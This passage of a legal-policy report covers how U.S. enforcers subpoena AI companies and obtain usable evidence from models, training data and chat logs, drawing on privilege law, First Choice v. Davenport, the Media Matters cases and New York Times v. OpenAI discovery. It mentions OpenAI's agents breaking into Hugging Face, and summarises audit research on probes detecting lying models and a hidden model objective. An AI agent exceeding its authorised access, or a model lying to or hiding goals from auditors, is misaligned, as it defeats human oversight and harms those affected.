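Courts disagree more about documents that serve two purposes, such as a test report that both engineers and lawyers use. In a 2018 case over an FTC subpoena to the drug company Boehringer Ingelheim, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld attorney-client privilege where legal advice was "one of the significant purposes" of a communication, a fairly generous standard for companies. Courts have been stricter about a related protection for material that a party prepares because it expects litigation. In 2020 a federal court in Virginia ordered Capital One to hand over a security firm's report on a data breach, even though a law firm had commissioned it, because the bank would have wanted much the same report for business reasons.

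Most safety tests look more like the Capital One report. A developer tests a model to decide whether to release it, and would do so even if no lawyer were involved. A privilege claim is stronger for a review that lawyers order after an incident, when lawsuits are likely. But most federal appeals courts have held that a company that gives a privileged document to one government agency can no longer withhold it from other agencies or private plaintiffs. A company negotiating with dozens of states may therefore prefer to write a separate factual report for them.

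### Are chat logs private communications?

People tell chatbots about their health, their marriages and their crimes, so a company's strongest objection to a demand for logs may be that handing them over would violate its users' privacy. The law on this is unsettled.

For much of the twentieth century, courts held that people lose Fourth Amendment protection for records they hand to a business, such as a bank. Courts have since made exceptions. In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), a federal appeals court held that the government needs a warrant to obtain the contents of a person's emails from an email provider. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court required a warrant for a long record of a phone's location. A chatbot conversation can be at least as revealing as an email. But an email provider only carries messages, while a chatbot company receives them and writes the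 replies, so an enforcer can argue that the user was corresponding with the company itself.

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 raises the same difficulty under statute. It restricts what two kinds of service may disclose to the government. An electronic communication service lets users send and receive messages, and the government needs a warrant for the contents of messages that such a service has stored for 180 days or less. A remote computing service stores or processes data for the public. The government can obtain the contents it holds, or messages stored for more than 180 days, with an administrative subpoena if it notifies the customer first. Since Warshak, large email providers have generally insisted on a warrant for contents of any age.

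A chatbot does not fit either definition neatly. Courts have held that an ordinary business website is not a communication service merely because customers send it messages, and a company could have trouble explaining why a chatbot is different. A chatbot is closer to a remote computing service, since the user sends text for a computer to process. But the Act's rule for these services covers only data that the provider holds solely to store or process it for the customer, and only if the provider has no permission to use the contents for anything else. Many consumer chatbots' terms allow the company to train on conversations, and those terms may deprive it of its best statutory ground for protecting its users. A company whose business contracts forbid training could rely on the Act with more confidence.

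The FTC and state consumer protection staff generally cannot obtain search warrants, so a warrant requirement would prevent them from getting chatbot conversations unless users agreed to disclosure. A person who complains about a chatbot can consent or supply a copy of the conversation. An enforcer can also order the company to report, under oath, how many conversations fell into a category, without handing over their contents. A count discloses no one's messages, so a company would struggle to refuse it on privacy grounds.

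### Can a state reach a company elsewhere?

A state court can order an out-of-state company to comply with a subpoena only if the company has enough connection with the state. If the company is neither incorporated nor based there, the dispute must also relate to what it does there. A developer based in San Francisco could raise this objection against nearly every state attorney general.

An objection to personal jurisdiction would rarely succeed against a demand about a product that the company sells nationwide. In *Ford Motor Co. v. Montana Eighth Judicial District Court* (2021), Ford objected that it had not sold the cars at issue in the states where they crashed. The Supreme Court held that Ford could still be sued in those states because it had served the market for those models there. A developer that sells subscriptions to Alabamians is in much the same position if the state asks about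 the chatbot they use. The developer has a better objection if the demand concerns conduct with little connection to the state's residents, such as an internal test of an unreleased model. OpenAI could make that objection to Alabama's sixteen requests about the Hugging Face intrusion. The state's best reply is that the test is relevant to safety promises made to its residents.

### First Choice and the right to sue first

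Companies mostly raise the objections discussed so far after an enforcer has gone to court. In April 2026 the Supreme Court's *First Choice Women's Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport* (2026) made it easier for some subpoena recipients to sue first.

First Choice is a religious nonprofit in New Jersey that counsels pregnant women and does not provide abortions. In 2022 the state's attorney general, Matthew Platkin, set up a "Reproductive Rights Strike Force", which issued a consumer alert accusing such groups of misleading the public. His office had received no complaints about First Choice, but in 2023 it sent the group a subpoena for 28 categories of documents. These included the names, addresses, phone numbers and employers of everyone who had donated other than through one particular webpage. Platkin later said he wanted to ask a sample of donors whether the group had misled them. Two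 days before the deadline, First Choice sued in federal court, arguing that the demand would frighten donors away.

The lower courts dismissed the suit because no state court had ordered compliance, so in their view the subpoena had not yet injured anyone. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. Justice Gorsuch wrote that a demand for donors' names discourages people from associating with a group as soon as the state makes it and for as long as it is outstanding. A donor deciding whether to give cannot know whether a judge will enforce it. Platkin had exempted one webpage and would accept a court order keeping the names confidential, but this did not remove the injury, since donors might fear the attorney general himself knowing their names. The justices also mentioned in passing that hackers can expose confidential records. A developer worried about the security of its model weights could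 quote that remark, although it concerned donors and was not the basis of the decision.

The decision is about standing, a party's right to bring its dispute to federal court. The Supreme Court did not decide whether New Jersey's subpoena violated the First Amendment, and it returned the case to the appeals court. It also did not rule on whether a federal court should sometimes step aside for a state case already under way, because Platkin had not argued the point. Nor did it decide whether a recipient could sue based only on a threatened enforcement action, without showing that the demand was already deterring speech or association.

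The last point matters most to ordinary businesses, which usually object to the cost of complying or to disclosing confidential information rather than to lost freedom of speech. In *Decision Analysis—First Choice Women's Resource Centers v. Davenport* (2026), the law firm King & Spalding expects the ruling to give recipients with First Amendment objections more leverage in negotiations, but warns that it does not open every subpoena to an immediate challenge in federal court.

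Federal demands are a separate problem because, in two older cases, the Court had refused to let plaintiffs sue in advance over federal subpoenas, since they could raise their objections when the government asked a federal court to enforce them. The justices distinguished those cases partly because the plaintiffs had complained only of future injuries. A recipient of an FTC demand who can show a present injury might therefore be able to sue in advance.

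### The Media Matters cases

Media Matters, a nonprofit that criticises conservative media, has challenged both kinds of demand. In November 2023 it reported that advertisements on X, Elon Musk's social media platform, were appearing next to antisemitic posts. On 20 November X sued Media Matters, and the Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, opened an investigation under the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act. Paxton called the group a "radical anti-free speech organization" and sent it a civil investigative demand (CID) for records of its funding, reporting process and contacts with advertisers.

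Media Matters sued Paxton in Washington, where it is based, and a judge temporarily blocked the demand. The D.C. Circuit upheld that order in May 2025 in *Media Matters for America v. Paxton*. The group had supplied affidavits from staff who said they had begun to censor their own reporting. Paxton did not dispute that the investigation was retaliatory. Few enforcers would concede that, so the case gives less guidance on how much proof of motive a recipient needs when the enforcer contests it.

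The ruling also affects where such disputes take place. Paxton had sent a process server to Washington to deliver the demand, and the appeals court held that he could therefore be sued there. The legal blog Regulatory Oversight describes the decision as a sign that federal courts are increasingly willing to exercise jurisdiction over out-of-state attorneys general. California courts need not follow the ruling, which rested partly on Washington's own statute, but if they did, a state that served a demand on a developer in San Francisco could have to defend it there. Bloomberg Law's *Media Matters Shielded From Records Bid Over Musk's X Report* says that one of the judges seemed doubtful during argument that Paxton could demand records from any news outlet in the country whose reporting he thought misleading.

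The FTC sent its own demand in May 2025, over alleged collusion between Media Matters and companies that had stopped advertising on X. It asked for all of the group's studies of digital advertising and the "data sets and code" needed to replicate them (D.C. Circuit, 2025). A judge blocked the demand in August, and in October the appeals court voted two to one to keep the block in place while the FTC appealed. The majority noted that the demand did not identify any law that Media Matters might have broken or any conduct under investigation, but added that the FTC could still try to show that it would have sent the demand without any retaliatory motive.

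No appeals court will now decide that case. U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *Andrew Ferguson targets news media as FTC chair* (2025, since updated) records that the FTC withdrew the demand on 16 April 2026, saying that a settlement with three advertising agencies had resolved the matter. Media Matters accused the FTC of trying to avoid an adverse ruling. Two weeks later, after the First Choice decision, Media Matters argued that the new ruling confirmed its right to sue before the FTC had tried to enforce the demand, as Dreid reported in *Media Matters Says Justices' New Ruling Secures Its FTC Win* (2026). The two sides then settled, with Media Matters dropping its suit on 4 May and the FTC agreeing never to send it a substantially similar demand.

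The FTC also withdrew related demands to NewsGuard and the Global Disinformation Index, which rate the reliability of news sites. By then NewsGuard had produced more than 41,000 pages and attended at least ten working sessions with FTC staff, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker. The FTC had rejected NewsGuard's petition to quash. A recipient that cooperates while objecting may therefore have handed over most of what it wanted to protect by the time the agency withdraws its demand.

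### When could an AI company make such a claim?

To prove retaliation, a company has to show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government responded in a way that would deter such speech, and that it did so because of the speech. An AI company's lobbying, published research and public criticism of officials count as protected speech. If an attorney general attacked a developer for opposing a bill and sent it a sweeping subpoena the same week, the developer would have a case much like Media Matters'.

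An investigation is much easier to defend when it follows an accident. The states that investigated OpenAI after its agents broke into Hugging Face had an obvious lawful reason to ask questions, and could argue that they would have asked them regardless of the company's public statements. Hostile press releases from enforcers would still be unwise, because a company's lawyers would quote them as evidence of motive.

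It is less clear that a model's replies are the company's speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, in a lawsuit over a teenager's death, declined to treat Character.AI's output as speech at that stage of the case. A company might instead argue that its choices about what the model will say resemble an editor's, so a demand for its system prompts and fine-tuning instructions intrudes on editorial judgement. Senator Cruz made a similar objection to the FTC's 2023 demand. But Oklahoma Press gave newspapers no general immunity from subpoenas under laws that apply to every business. A developer would need to show that the enforcer was targeting its viewpoint, not simply checking whether the product matched its advertising.

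Twitter tried an argument of this kind after it banned Donald Trump in 2021 and the Texas attorney general demanded its content moderation records. A federal appeals court dismissed the suit in 2022 as premature, in part because no court had enforced the demand. First Choice undermines that part of the reasoning, but Twitter would still have had to show that the demand was already changing the company's behavior.

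A demand for users' identities may be a developer's closest parallel to First Choice. Suppose a state that bans abortion demanded the names of everyone who had asked a chatbot how to end a pregnancy. People would probably stop asking well before any judge ruled on the demand, just as donors might stop giving. The justices relied on the right to associate, which a court would have to extend to people who were only looking for information. A company bringing such a case would need evidence like First Choice's, including statements from users that the demand had deterred them.

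### Does federal AI policy displace state subpoenas?

The Trump administration has tried to use pre-emption, the principle that federal law overrides conflicting state law, against state regulation of AI. On 11 December 2025 the president signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. It directed the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify the most onerous ones. It also directed the FTC to explain when a state law that makes a model alter truthful outputs conflicts with the federal ban on deception, and asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws.

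An executive order cannot repeal a state statute. Pre-emption must come from the Constitution, an act of Congress, or an agency using authority that Congress gave it. The order also targets laws written for AI, whereas most subpoenas to AI companies rest on consumer protection statutes that apply equally to other businesses, such as car dealers and gyms. A company that cited the order against such a subpoena would have to explain how answering questions about its advertising conflicts with a federal requirement.

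The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act is more open to challenge because it lets the attorney general demand descriptions of AI systems specifically. The order singles out state laws that may compel disclosure in violation of the First Amendment. A challenger would still face the objection that a company answering a Texas demand reports privately to an investigator after a complaint and doesn't have to publish anything.

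The order has not stopped states from using their general powers. Alabama and California subpoenaed OpenAI months after the order, and nine states sued the company in October and November 2026.

Congress could do much more to shield AI developers from state subpoenas. Federal law reserves the supervision of national banks largely to federal officials, and in *Cuomo v. Clearing House Association* (2009) the Supreme Court held that New York's attorney general therefore could not send those banks his own investigative subpoenas. He could still sue them for breaking valid state laws and seek evidence through discovery. Under a similar statute for AI developers, an attorney general would have to draft a complaint from public material, much as Florida appears to have done, and would see the company's records only if the case reached discovery.

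## How does an investigator get usable facts from models, training data and logs?

A company can answer a subpoena in full and still leave investigators with little they can use. It might hand over a model that they have no software to run, or logs with the important words blacked out. What investigators learn depends on details that lawyers may not think to argue about, such as which saved version of the model they get and who chooses which conversations they see.

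The fullest public record of these problems comes from a private lawsuit that The New York Times filed against OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for using its articles to train their models. Other publishers have since brought similar claims. The publishers want to know how much of their work is in the training data and how often ChatGPT repeats it to users. They are seeking this evidence through discovery, which has different rules from an investigative subpoena, but a state investigating harmful conversations would have to work with much the same files and storage systems.

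### What queries alone can show

An investigator with black-box access can only send inputs to a model and read its outputs. White-box access adds the weights and the calculations inside the model. Grey-box access is anything between the two, such as seeing the probability the model assigned to each word it produced. In 2024 Casper and colleagues argued that black-box access was insufficient for a rigorous audit. According to *Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025), Casper and colleagues also described "outside-the-box" access, meaning documentation, methods and internal test results. A subpoena is well suited to obtaining that material, whether or not it can also obtain the weights.

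Queries are most useful for measuring how often a model does something. An investigator who wants to know whether a chatbot discourages self-harm, as its maker advertises, can write several hundred messages in the style of a troubled teenager, send each one many times, and count the bad replies. The investigator can do much of this without a subpoena because the product is on sale. A subpoena helps when the company has withdrawn the version that caused the harm, or when it limits or bans accounts that send test messages in bulk.

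Outputs can also give some indication of why a system decided as it did. *Rule of Thumb* (Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues, 2026) fits a simple statistical model that predicts an AI system's decisions from features of its inputs, then ranks the features by how much each one improves the prediction. Two widely used alternatives need extra queries to explain a single decision, by default 500 for SHAP and 5,000 for LIME. The new method needs none, so an investigator could apply it to the logs of a résumé filter without running the filter. It can also include facts the system never received, such as an applicant's race. In a test on predicted court rulings, its explanations matched the passages that people had marked as important slightly better than SHAP's did. But the method finds what predicts a decision, which may not be what caused it, so a strong result is a reason to question the company's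 engineers rather than proof of discrimination.

### What white-box access adds

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tried to measure how much an auditor gains from deeper access. They trained a small neural network, called a probe, to act as the auditor, and varied how much of the audited model it could access, how many queries or transcripts it had, and how large it was. At the lowest level of access, the probe received only the model's answer. Higher levels added the raw scores behind the answer, then the hidden layers, which are the intermediate stages of calculation between input and output.

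In one task, the probe estimated the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups of people, a basic check for discrimination. The researchers built 1,650 small classifiers for this task. Deeper access reduced the probe's average error by only 0.01 to 0.03, while using up to 100 queries instead of 4 reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 if the probe was reasonably large. This makes sense because the gap is calculated from the classifier's outputs, so collecting more of them gives an auditor a better estimate.

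Another task was to detect cheating, since a developer who wants a biased system to look fair could answer an auditor's query with the model's response to some other input. With only the answers, the probe did no better than guessing, however many queries it had. With full access, its average score reached roughly 0.7, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A company would find it harder to fake every stage of a calculation than to swap the result.

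The last task was to tell whether a language model was lying. The test used four openly available models, the largest with 72 billion weights, and transcripts in which the system prompt told the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. The probe scored 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no access to the model's internals. It scored 0.92 with only 100 transcripts and access to the hidden layer nearest the output, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and that layer. Access to further layers added almost nothing. However, the probes did much worse on kinds of lie they had not been trained on. With the most data and full access, they averaged 0.99 on the kind they were trained on and 0.67 on new kinds, and the probes for two of the models did no better than chance on one new kind.

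An enforcer therefore has little need for a model's weights to find out how often a chatbot gives harmful replies. It has a better reason to seek inside access if it suspects the company of doctoring the test sessions. Weights would be a poor way to prove that a chatbot lied, because a defence expert could point to the drop from 0.99 to 0.67. The exact figures should not be expected to hold for a commercial product, since the classifiers in the first two tasks were tiny and the lies came from a benchmark.

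White-box access may matter more when nobody knows what to look for. Goyal and colleagues mention a 2025 exercise in which a team with access to a model's weights and training data found a hidden objective that a team limited to queries missed.

METR had little access when it examined the Hugging Face intrusion for OpenAI. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report. An enforcer with a subpoena could write its own questions, and could ask a court to order tests on the main model if OpenAI refused.

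### Why the same prompt gives different answers

At each step in writing a reply, a language model calculates a probability for every possible next word or word fragment, and the software around it picks one, usually with some randomness. A different word early in a reply can change what the rest says. Developers can set the software to always pick the most likely word, but replies may still vary because servers process many users' requests together. The way servers group requests affects tiny rounding errors, which can change which of two nearly tied words the software picks.

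A company proves very little if it reruns a customer's prompt once and gets a harmless reply. Suppose the model gives a harmful reply in 2% of runs. Someone who tries the prompt ten times will still miss the problem about four times in five, and it takes about 150 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it.

The runs are useful only if the tester uses the right version of the model with the system prompt, filters and settings in use at the time. The product name does not reliably identify the version, because a company can update the model without changing the name. The tester also needs any memories the chatbot stored from earlier conversations and copies of any web pages it retrieved, since those pages may have changed. A company that logs only the visible messages will have lost some of this information.

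An investigator can also check whether the company has supplied the right version of the model. A tester who can see word probabilities can feed a logged conversation into the supplied model and calculate how likely it was to produce each word of the logged reply. If many of those words were very unlikely, the version or settings are probably wrong. This test needs grey-box access, but the weights can stay on the company's computers.

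### Searching training data

Training corpora are too large to read, so an investigator has to search them. Engineers can find copied text by indexing every short run of consecutive words, known as an n-gram, and looking up runs from the document in question. "Fuzzy" matching also catches text with small edits, but neither method reliably finds a paraphrase or a translation. An empty result can also mislead if staff searched the wrong copy of the corpus. Developers filter their raw downloads, remove duplicates and combine sources before training, so the text used to train a model may differ a lot from the text they collected.

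Records often show where training data came from more easily than the text itself does. Crawling software can record each page's address and date, and a company that bought data should have contracts and invoices. The FTC's case against Workado concerned what kind of writing the company had used to train its detector, and a reliable list of sources could have settled that without anyone searching the text.

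An investigator without the training data can give the model the opening of a document and see whether it continues word for word. A long exact continuation is strong evidence that the model trained on the text. Failure to continue it is weak evidence that the model did not, because models memorise only part of their training data and companies filter outputs to prevent copying.

The Times case shows what can happen when the company keeps the corpus and outsiders search it. The publishers described their inspection in a July 2026 motion asking the court to punish OpenAI (News Plaintiffs, 2026). According to them, OpenAI told the court in September 2024 that it had no tools to search its training datasets efficiently. It offered a "sandbox", a room in San Francisco where the publishers' experts could search the data on laptops it supplied. The publishers reported nearly a dozen disruptions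 in the first week, and said that OpenAI had refused to install some of their software and had shut down searches in progress. In November 2024, they say, OpenAI's engineers erased the publishers' programs and search results from one of the machines. The two sides then spent three more months negotiating searches for OpenAI to run itself.

The publishers now allege that OpenAI could search the data all along. They say Project Giraffe, an internal effort to stop ChatGPT from repeating its training text, had already built search tools and looked for their articles. Much of the supporting testimony is blacked out in the public version. 24matins' *La guerre du copyright entre la presse américain et OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI rejects the accusations and cites the protection of its users.

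Whoever is right, supervised inspection was slow, and the company's own engineers might have answered the question faster. An enforcer has an advantage because, before agreeing to any inspection, it can demand a sworn list of every search tool the company has and every relevant search it has run. Inspection then works better as a check on those answers than as the main source of evidence.

### Logs that survive long enough to search

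OpenAI's storage system shows why the timing of a preservation demand matters. OpenAI (2025) told the court that it compresses conversations before moving them to long-term storage, after which staff can search only limited details, such as the date. Finding every conversation that mentioned The New York Times would require decompressing billions of them. But according to the publishers, OpenAI first keeps conversations for about 30 days in tables that staff can search. An investigator who sends a preservation demand within that month should ask the company to keep a searchable copy, since a compressed copy satisfies an ordinary demand but may cost a great deal to search later.

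Some conversations never reach long-term storage. The publishers say that OpenAI destroyed nearly all logs of its API, the service through which other companies' software uses its models. OpenAI also told them that it did not control the logs of its enterprise customers. Consumers can delete conversations or use a temporary mode, and they may well do so more often when the subject is sensitive. If so, the surviving logs underrepresent the conversations that a consumer protection agency cares about most.

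On 13 May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who manages the exchange of evidence in the case, ordered OpenAI to keep all output logs that it would otherwise delete. Sam Altman called the publishers' request inappropriate and said the company would appeal. The order covered conversations that users had asked OpenAI to erase. It stopped applying to new conversations that autumn. The publishers say OpenAI kept deleting logs while the order was in force, and Wang said in February 2026 that compliance was still an open issue.

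A narrower order might have preserved most of the useful evidence with less harm to privacy. It could have covered everything the company's safety filters flagged, plus a random 1% of conversations chosen on the day they took place, before anyone knew which ones users would delete. An enforcer has to ask for such an order at the start because of the storage schedule.

### The fight over 20 million conversations

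The publishers first proposed a sample of more than 1.4 billion conversations, later asked for 120 million and eventually accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million. They chose the conversations from a list of basic details, without seeing the contents. The two sides then disputed the terms of the agreement. OpenAI wanted to search the sample for the publishers' content and hand over only the matches. It argued that, by the publishers' own estimate, only 0.001% to 0.006% of conversations were relevant (200 to 1,200 of the 20 million) and that the rest were private.

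Search terms are unreliable for measuring how often something happens because they can miss cases. For example, a search for a newspaper's name would miss chatbot replies that repeat the newspaper's articles without naming it. The problem is worse for conduct such as sycophancy, which has no distinctive vocabulary. The party that writes the search terms can also influence the result.

Wang ordered OpenAI in November 2025 to produce the entire sample with identifying details removed. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that the district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld the order in January and rejected OpenAI's search proposal and privacy objection. Stein wrote that OpenAI had cited no case requiring a court to order the least burdensome discovery. He gave users' privacy less weight because they had voluntarily shared their conversations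 with OpenAI.

By then OpenAI had produced the sample, but its redaction software had made about 19 billion deletions, more than a thousand for a typical conversation. Wang called this "frankly mindboggling" and ordered the work redone (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026, *Volume of redactions in ChatGPT discovery logs ‘mindboggling,’ US judge says*). A less redacted version arrived a week before the deadline for gathering evidence. The publishers complain that it still hides some of their names and web addresses, which they need to search for. In a defamation case, a state would have the same problem if a company removed every name, since the names of the people a chatbot had made false claims about would be the evidence.

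OpenAI had also replaced more than a million conversations in the sample, which it had deleted after the publishers chose them, and another 731,402 after what it called a processing error. The publishers' expert argues that this left too few conversations in which ChatGPT had looked up articles online. Replacing a few conversations at random would do little harm, but a sample becomes unreliable if the missing conversations differ systematically from their replacements.

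In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce two more sets of logs, of 78 million and 10 million, and to agree with the publishers on how to protect users' privacy, according to an excerpt of the ruling in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang just issued an important ruling on discovery disputes* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that these logs predate the filter OpenAI introduced to stop ChatGPT repeating protected text. A sample drawn only from later months would have measured how well the filter worked but shown little about the product that earlier customers used.

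The publishers say that identifying details had been removed from the 78 million conversations by June 2023, two years before OpenAI was estimating the cost of removing them from 20 million. In May 2026 OpenAI told the publishers that the set had been available on their inspection machine for over a year. The publishers had not recognised it there, and apparently neither had the lawyers who had resisted producing it. A list of OpenAI's datasets, with plain descriptions, might have saved both sides months.

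### A witness who did not know

A well-prepared witness might have told the publishers about these datasets sooner. In January 2026 OpenAI sent an engineer, Vincent Monaco, to testify on its behalf about Project Giraffe. In *Opinion & Order Re: Monaco Deposition* (Wang, 2026), the judge found that Monaco had prepared for two to five hours and had spoken only to lawyers. He said at least 18 times that he could not answer "offhand", and OpenAI's counsel objected more than 200 times. Wang ruled that Monaco was not sufficiently prepared and that the objections and evasive answers had frustrated the questioning. The publishers got another three and a half hours with him, and most of their allegations about OpenAI's search tools rest on that second session.

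In their July motion, the publishers asked the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million conversations and to treat it as established that ChatGPT substantially repeated their work. Their lawyer, Steven Lieberman, accused OpenAI of "hiding and destroying evidence", according to ABC News' *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026). These remain allegations. The publishers were also still awaiting a summary judgment ruling in the larger copyright dispute in early November, according to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026).

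### What carries over to a subpoena

An FTC witness who speaks for a company must also testify to what the company knows or can reasonably find out, so Wang's ruling is a good guide to how well that witness must be prepared. A company that has told one court how it stores logs will find it hard to tell an agency something different. If a company says a large sample is impossible, an enforcer can cite the 20 million logs.

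The privacy ruling is a weaker precedent for agencies. Stein weighed private parties' need for evidence, whereas the Stored Communications Act specifically restricts disclosure to the government, and courts have not settled how it applies to chatbots. An agency should not assume that it can obtain the contents of 20 million conversations just because a newspaper could. It also has no judge supervising its investigation, whereas Wang held repeated hearings and issued several orders before the publishers got a usable sample.

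Relevance still matters in both settings. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Denied Request to Obtain New York Times' AI Tool Logs* (2025) reports that Wang refused to give OpenAI and Microsoft the logs of an AI tool that the Times used internally, because the logs were neither relevant nor proportional to the needs of the case.

### How many logs are enough?

Investigators can often manage with far fewer than 20 million logs. Suppose a chatbot encourages self-harm in 1 of every 10,000 conversations. A random sample of 30,000 conversations has about a 95% chance of including at least one case, because the chance of including none is 0.9999^30,000, or about 5%. As a rule of thumb, an investigator needs a random sample of about 3N conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing a behavior that occurs once in every N.

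Measuring how often a behavior occurs takes many more logs than finding one example. If it occurs in 1 in 10,000 logs, a sample of 30,000 would contain three cases on average. If an investigator found exactly three, the true rate could plausibly be between about 1 in 48,000 and 1 in 3,400. Estimating the rate to within about 20% takes roughly 100 cases, which would require about a million logs.

Twenty million logs would contain about 2,000 cases, enough to estimate the rate closely and compare months or age groups. But no team can read 20 million conversations, so investigators would need software to pick out the suspicious ones. Even if the software caught every real case and wrongly flagged only 1% of harmless conversations, it would raise about 200,000 false alarms, and only about one flagged conversation in a hundred would be real. A full-time reviewer who spent a minute on each flagged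 conversation would need more than a year and a half to check them all.

Instead of checking every flagged conversation, the investigator can check a random 5,000, which should contain about 50 real cases, enough for a rough estimate of the total. A second detector could also screen the flagged conversations. If its mistakes were unrelated to the first one's, it would cut the false alarms to about 2,000. In practice, similar software tends to misjudge the same conversations, such as fiction about suicide, so the improvement would probably be smaller.

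Finding out what a detector misses is harder. If it overlooked a tenth of the real cases, there would be 200 missed cases among nearly 20 million unflagged conversations, and an investigator would have to read about 300,000 of those conversations for a 95% chance of finding one. An easier test is to run the detector on conversations that users or their families have already complained about and see how many it catches. Checking for missed cases matters when a company offers its own filter's count as the measure of harm.

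A chatbot might reinforce someone's delusion over months without any single conversation looking alarming. To study that, an investigator should sample users rather than single conversations, and read each user's conversations together. This is possible only if the company replaces account names with consistent codes instead of deleting them.

Research on simpler systems confirms that small or incomplete data can lead to wrong conclusions. Zaccour and colleagues simulated audits of two prediction models, one for reoffending among people on parole in Georgia and one for public health insurance in New York. The parole model slightly disadvantaged Black people, but more than 10% of the simulated audits with samples of 1,000, and a quarter of those with samples of 500, wrongly suggested that it disadvantaged white people. Removing a single important field before the auditor ran the model could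 also mislead the auditor. Large biases were much harder to miss, though auditors with small samples could still misjudge their size.

Totals stayed far more reliable than individual records. The researchers added random noise to each group's counts of right and wrong predictions, a technique called differential privacy that hides whether any one person is in the data. With more than 5,000 records, the results were reliable even under strong privacy protection. The paper also reports that such totals, without any individual records, served as evidence of indirect discrimination in legal proceedings over the Dutch tax authority's childcare benefits algorithm. An enforcer that cannot lawfully obtain conversations may therefore still build much of its case from counts, provided it decides what the company counts.

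### What a well-drafted request would specify

Suppose a state is investigating whether a chatbot encouraged self-harm among its residents in the first half of 2026. The state could send the company requests like these.

| Subject | Example of what to ask for |
|---|---|
| Inventory | A sworn list of every dataset holding conversations from the period, including research copies, with a plain description, its dates and size, and whether staff can search it |
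| Search tools | Every tool that staff have used to search conversations or training data, and the results of every past search for self-harm |
| Model | Each version that served the state's residents, with its dates; a frozen copy of the weights, system prompts, filters and settings; and a hash of each copy |
| Testing | Supervised sessions in which state experts can send each version up to 50,000 messages under its original settings and record the word probabilities |
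| Training data | The instructions for fine-tuning on self-harm, a random sample of the examples, and a list of sources for the rest |
| Sample of logs | 100,000 conversations drawn at random, using a starting number that the state supplies to the selection software, with a list of any that are missing and no substitutes |
| Counts | The number of conversations in the sample that meet the state's written definition of encouragement, by month and age group, with two reviewers judging each flagged conversation |
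| Redaction | Consistent codes in place of names and contact details, with dates, age groups and model versions left in |
| Format | Database files with an explanation of each field, instead of the page images that Alabama requested by default |
| Witness | Someone who has spoken to the engineers responsible for the logs and the filter |

The state might never see the conversations behind the counts. Company staff could review the sample using the state's definition, and the state could ask for a conversation's contents only if the user consents or a court allows disclosure. To check the reviewers, the state could give them invented conversations, some of them harmful, without saying which.

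The state should request preservation first, because of the 30-day tables, and should get the inventory before the sample so that it knows what it is sampling from. Before preparing the full sample, the company should send 1,000 finished records for the state's technical staff to try to use. If OpenAI had done this with its redacted logs, the publishers could have objected within days, before it had processed 20 million of them.

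## What evidence does it take to prove a violation?

An enforcer with a usable sample of logs still has to connect the logs to each element of a violation and show that they are admissible in court.

### From relevance to reasonable doubt

The FTC can demand information that is relevant to an investigation, but it needs more to file a complaint. Under Section 5 of the FTC Act, in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, it must have "reason to believe" that a company has broken or is breaking the law, and must think that a case would serve the public. The company usually cannot ask a court to review that belief until the case is over, as the Supreme Court held in *FTC v. Standard Oil Company of California* (1980).

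To win a civil case, the enforcer must prove each element by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that each is more likely true than not. If the FTC finds the facts in its own administrative hearing, an appeals court must accept any findings supported by evidence.

Penalties require more proof than a violation alone. The FTC can seek them under Section 5 from a company that knowingly broke one of its rules, or that knew the FTC had already condemned the same conduct in an order against someone else. A consent order does not count as such an order, so the FTC's settlements with AI companies have not exposed other developers to penalties for similar conduct.

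In a criminal case, prosecutors must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt, and usually a guilty state of mind. Florida prosecutors investigating OpenAI over the Florida State University shooting already have the accused gunman's chat logs. The logs can show what ChatGPT told him, but not what anyone at OpenAI knew or intended.

### The elements, and the records that bear on them

In a deception case, the enforcer must prove that a claim or omission was misleading and material, meaning likely to affect consumers' choices. It need not prove that the company meant to deceive or that anyone suffered harm. The FTC presumes that express claims are material. It also expects companies to have a reasonable basis for factual claims when they make them, so the lack of a safety test can itself be evidence. In its case against DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer", the FTC alleged that the company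 had never tested whether the service performed as well as a human lawyer.

In an unfairness case, the FTC must prove all three parts of the statutory definition: the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, consumers could not reasonably avoid that injury, and the practice's benefits do not outweigh it. The FTC can consider established public policy as evidence, but not as the main basis for its finding.

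| Element | Company records that bear on it |
|---|---|
| Deception: a claim or omission | Advertisements, app store descriptions, safety pages, and system prompts that tell the chatbot how to describe itself |
| Deception: likely to mislead | Safety tests from before the claim, logs, and records of safeguards that staff switched off |
| Deception: material | Consumer research and data on which advertisements brought in subscribers |
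| Unfairness: substantial injury | Conversations, complaints, incident reports and monthly counts of harmful replies |
| Unfairness: not reasonably avoidable | Warnings, age checks, and parental controls with their default settings |
| Unfairness: not outweighed by benefits | Usage data, tests of safeguards the company considered, and messages about why it rejected them |

The last element is the hardest to prove from logs. A company can say that the same chatbot talked many other people out of harming themselves, and it may be right. The enforcer's best answer is an internal test of a safeguard that the company never adopted. If the safeguard would have removed most harmful replies and left the helpful ones alone, the enforcer only has to weigh the harm it would have prevented against what users would have lost by having it, rather than weigh the product's total harm against its total benefits.

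### Rytr and the potential for misuse

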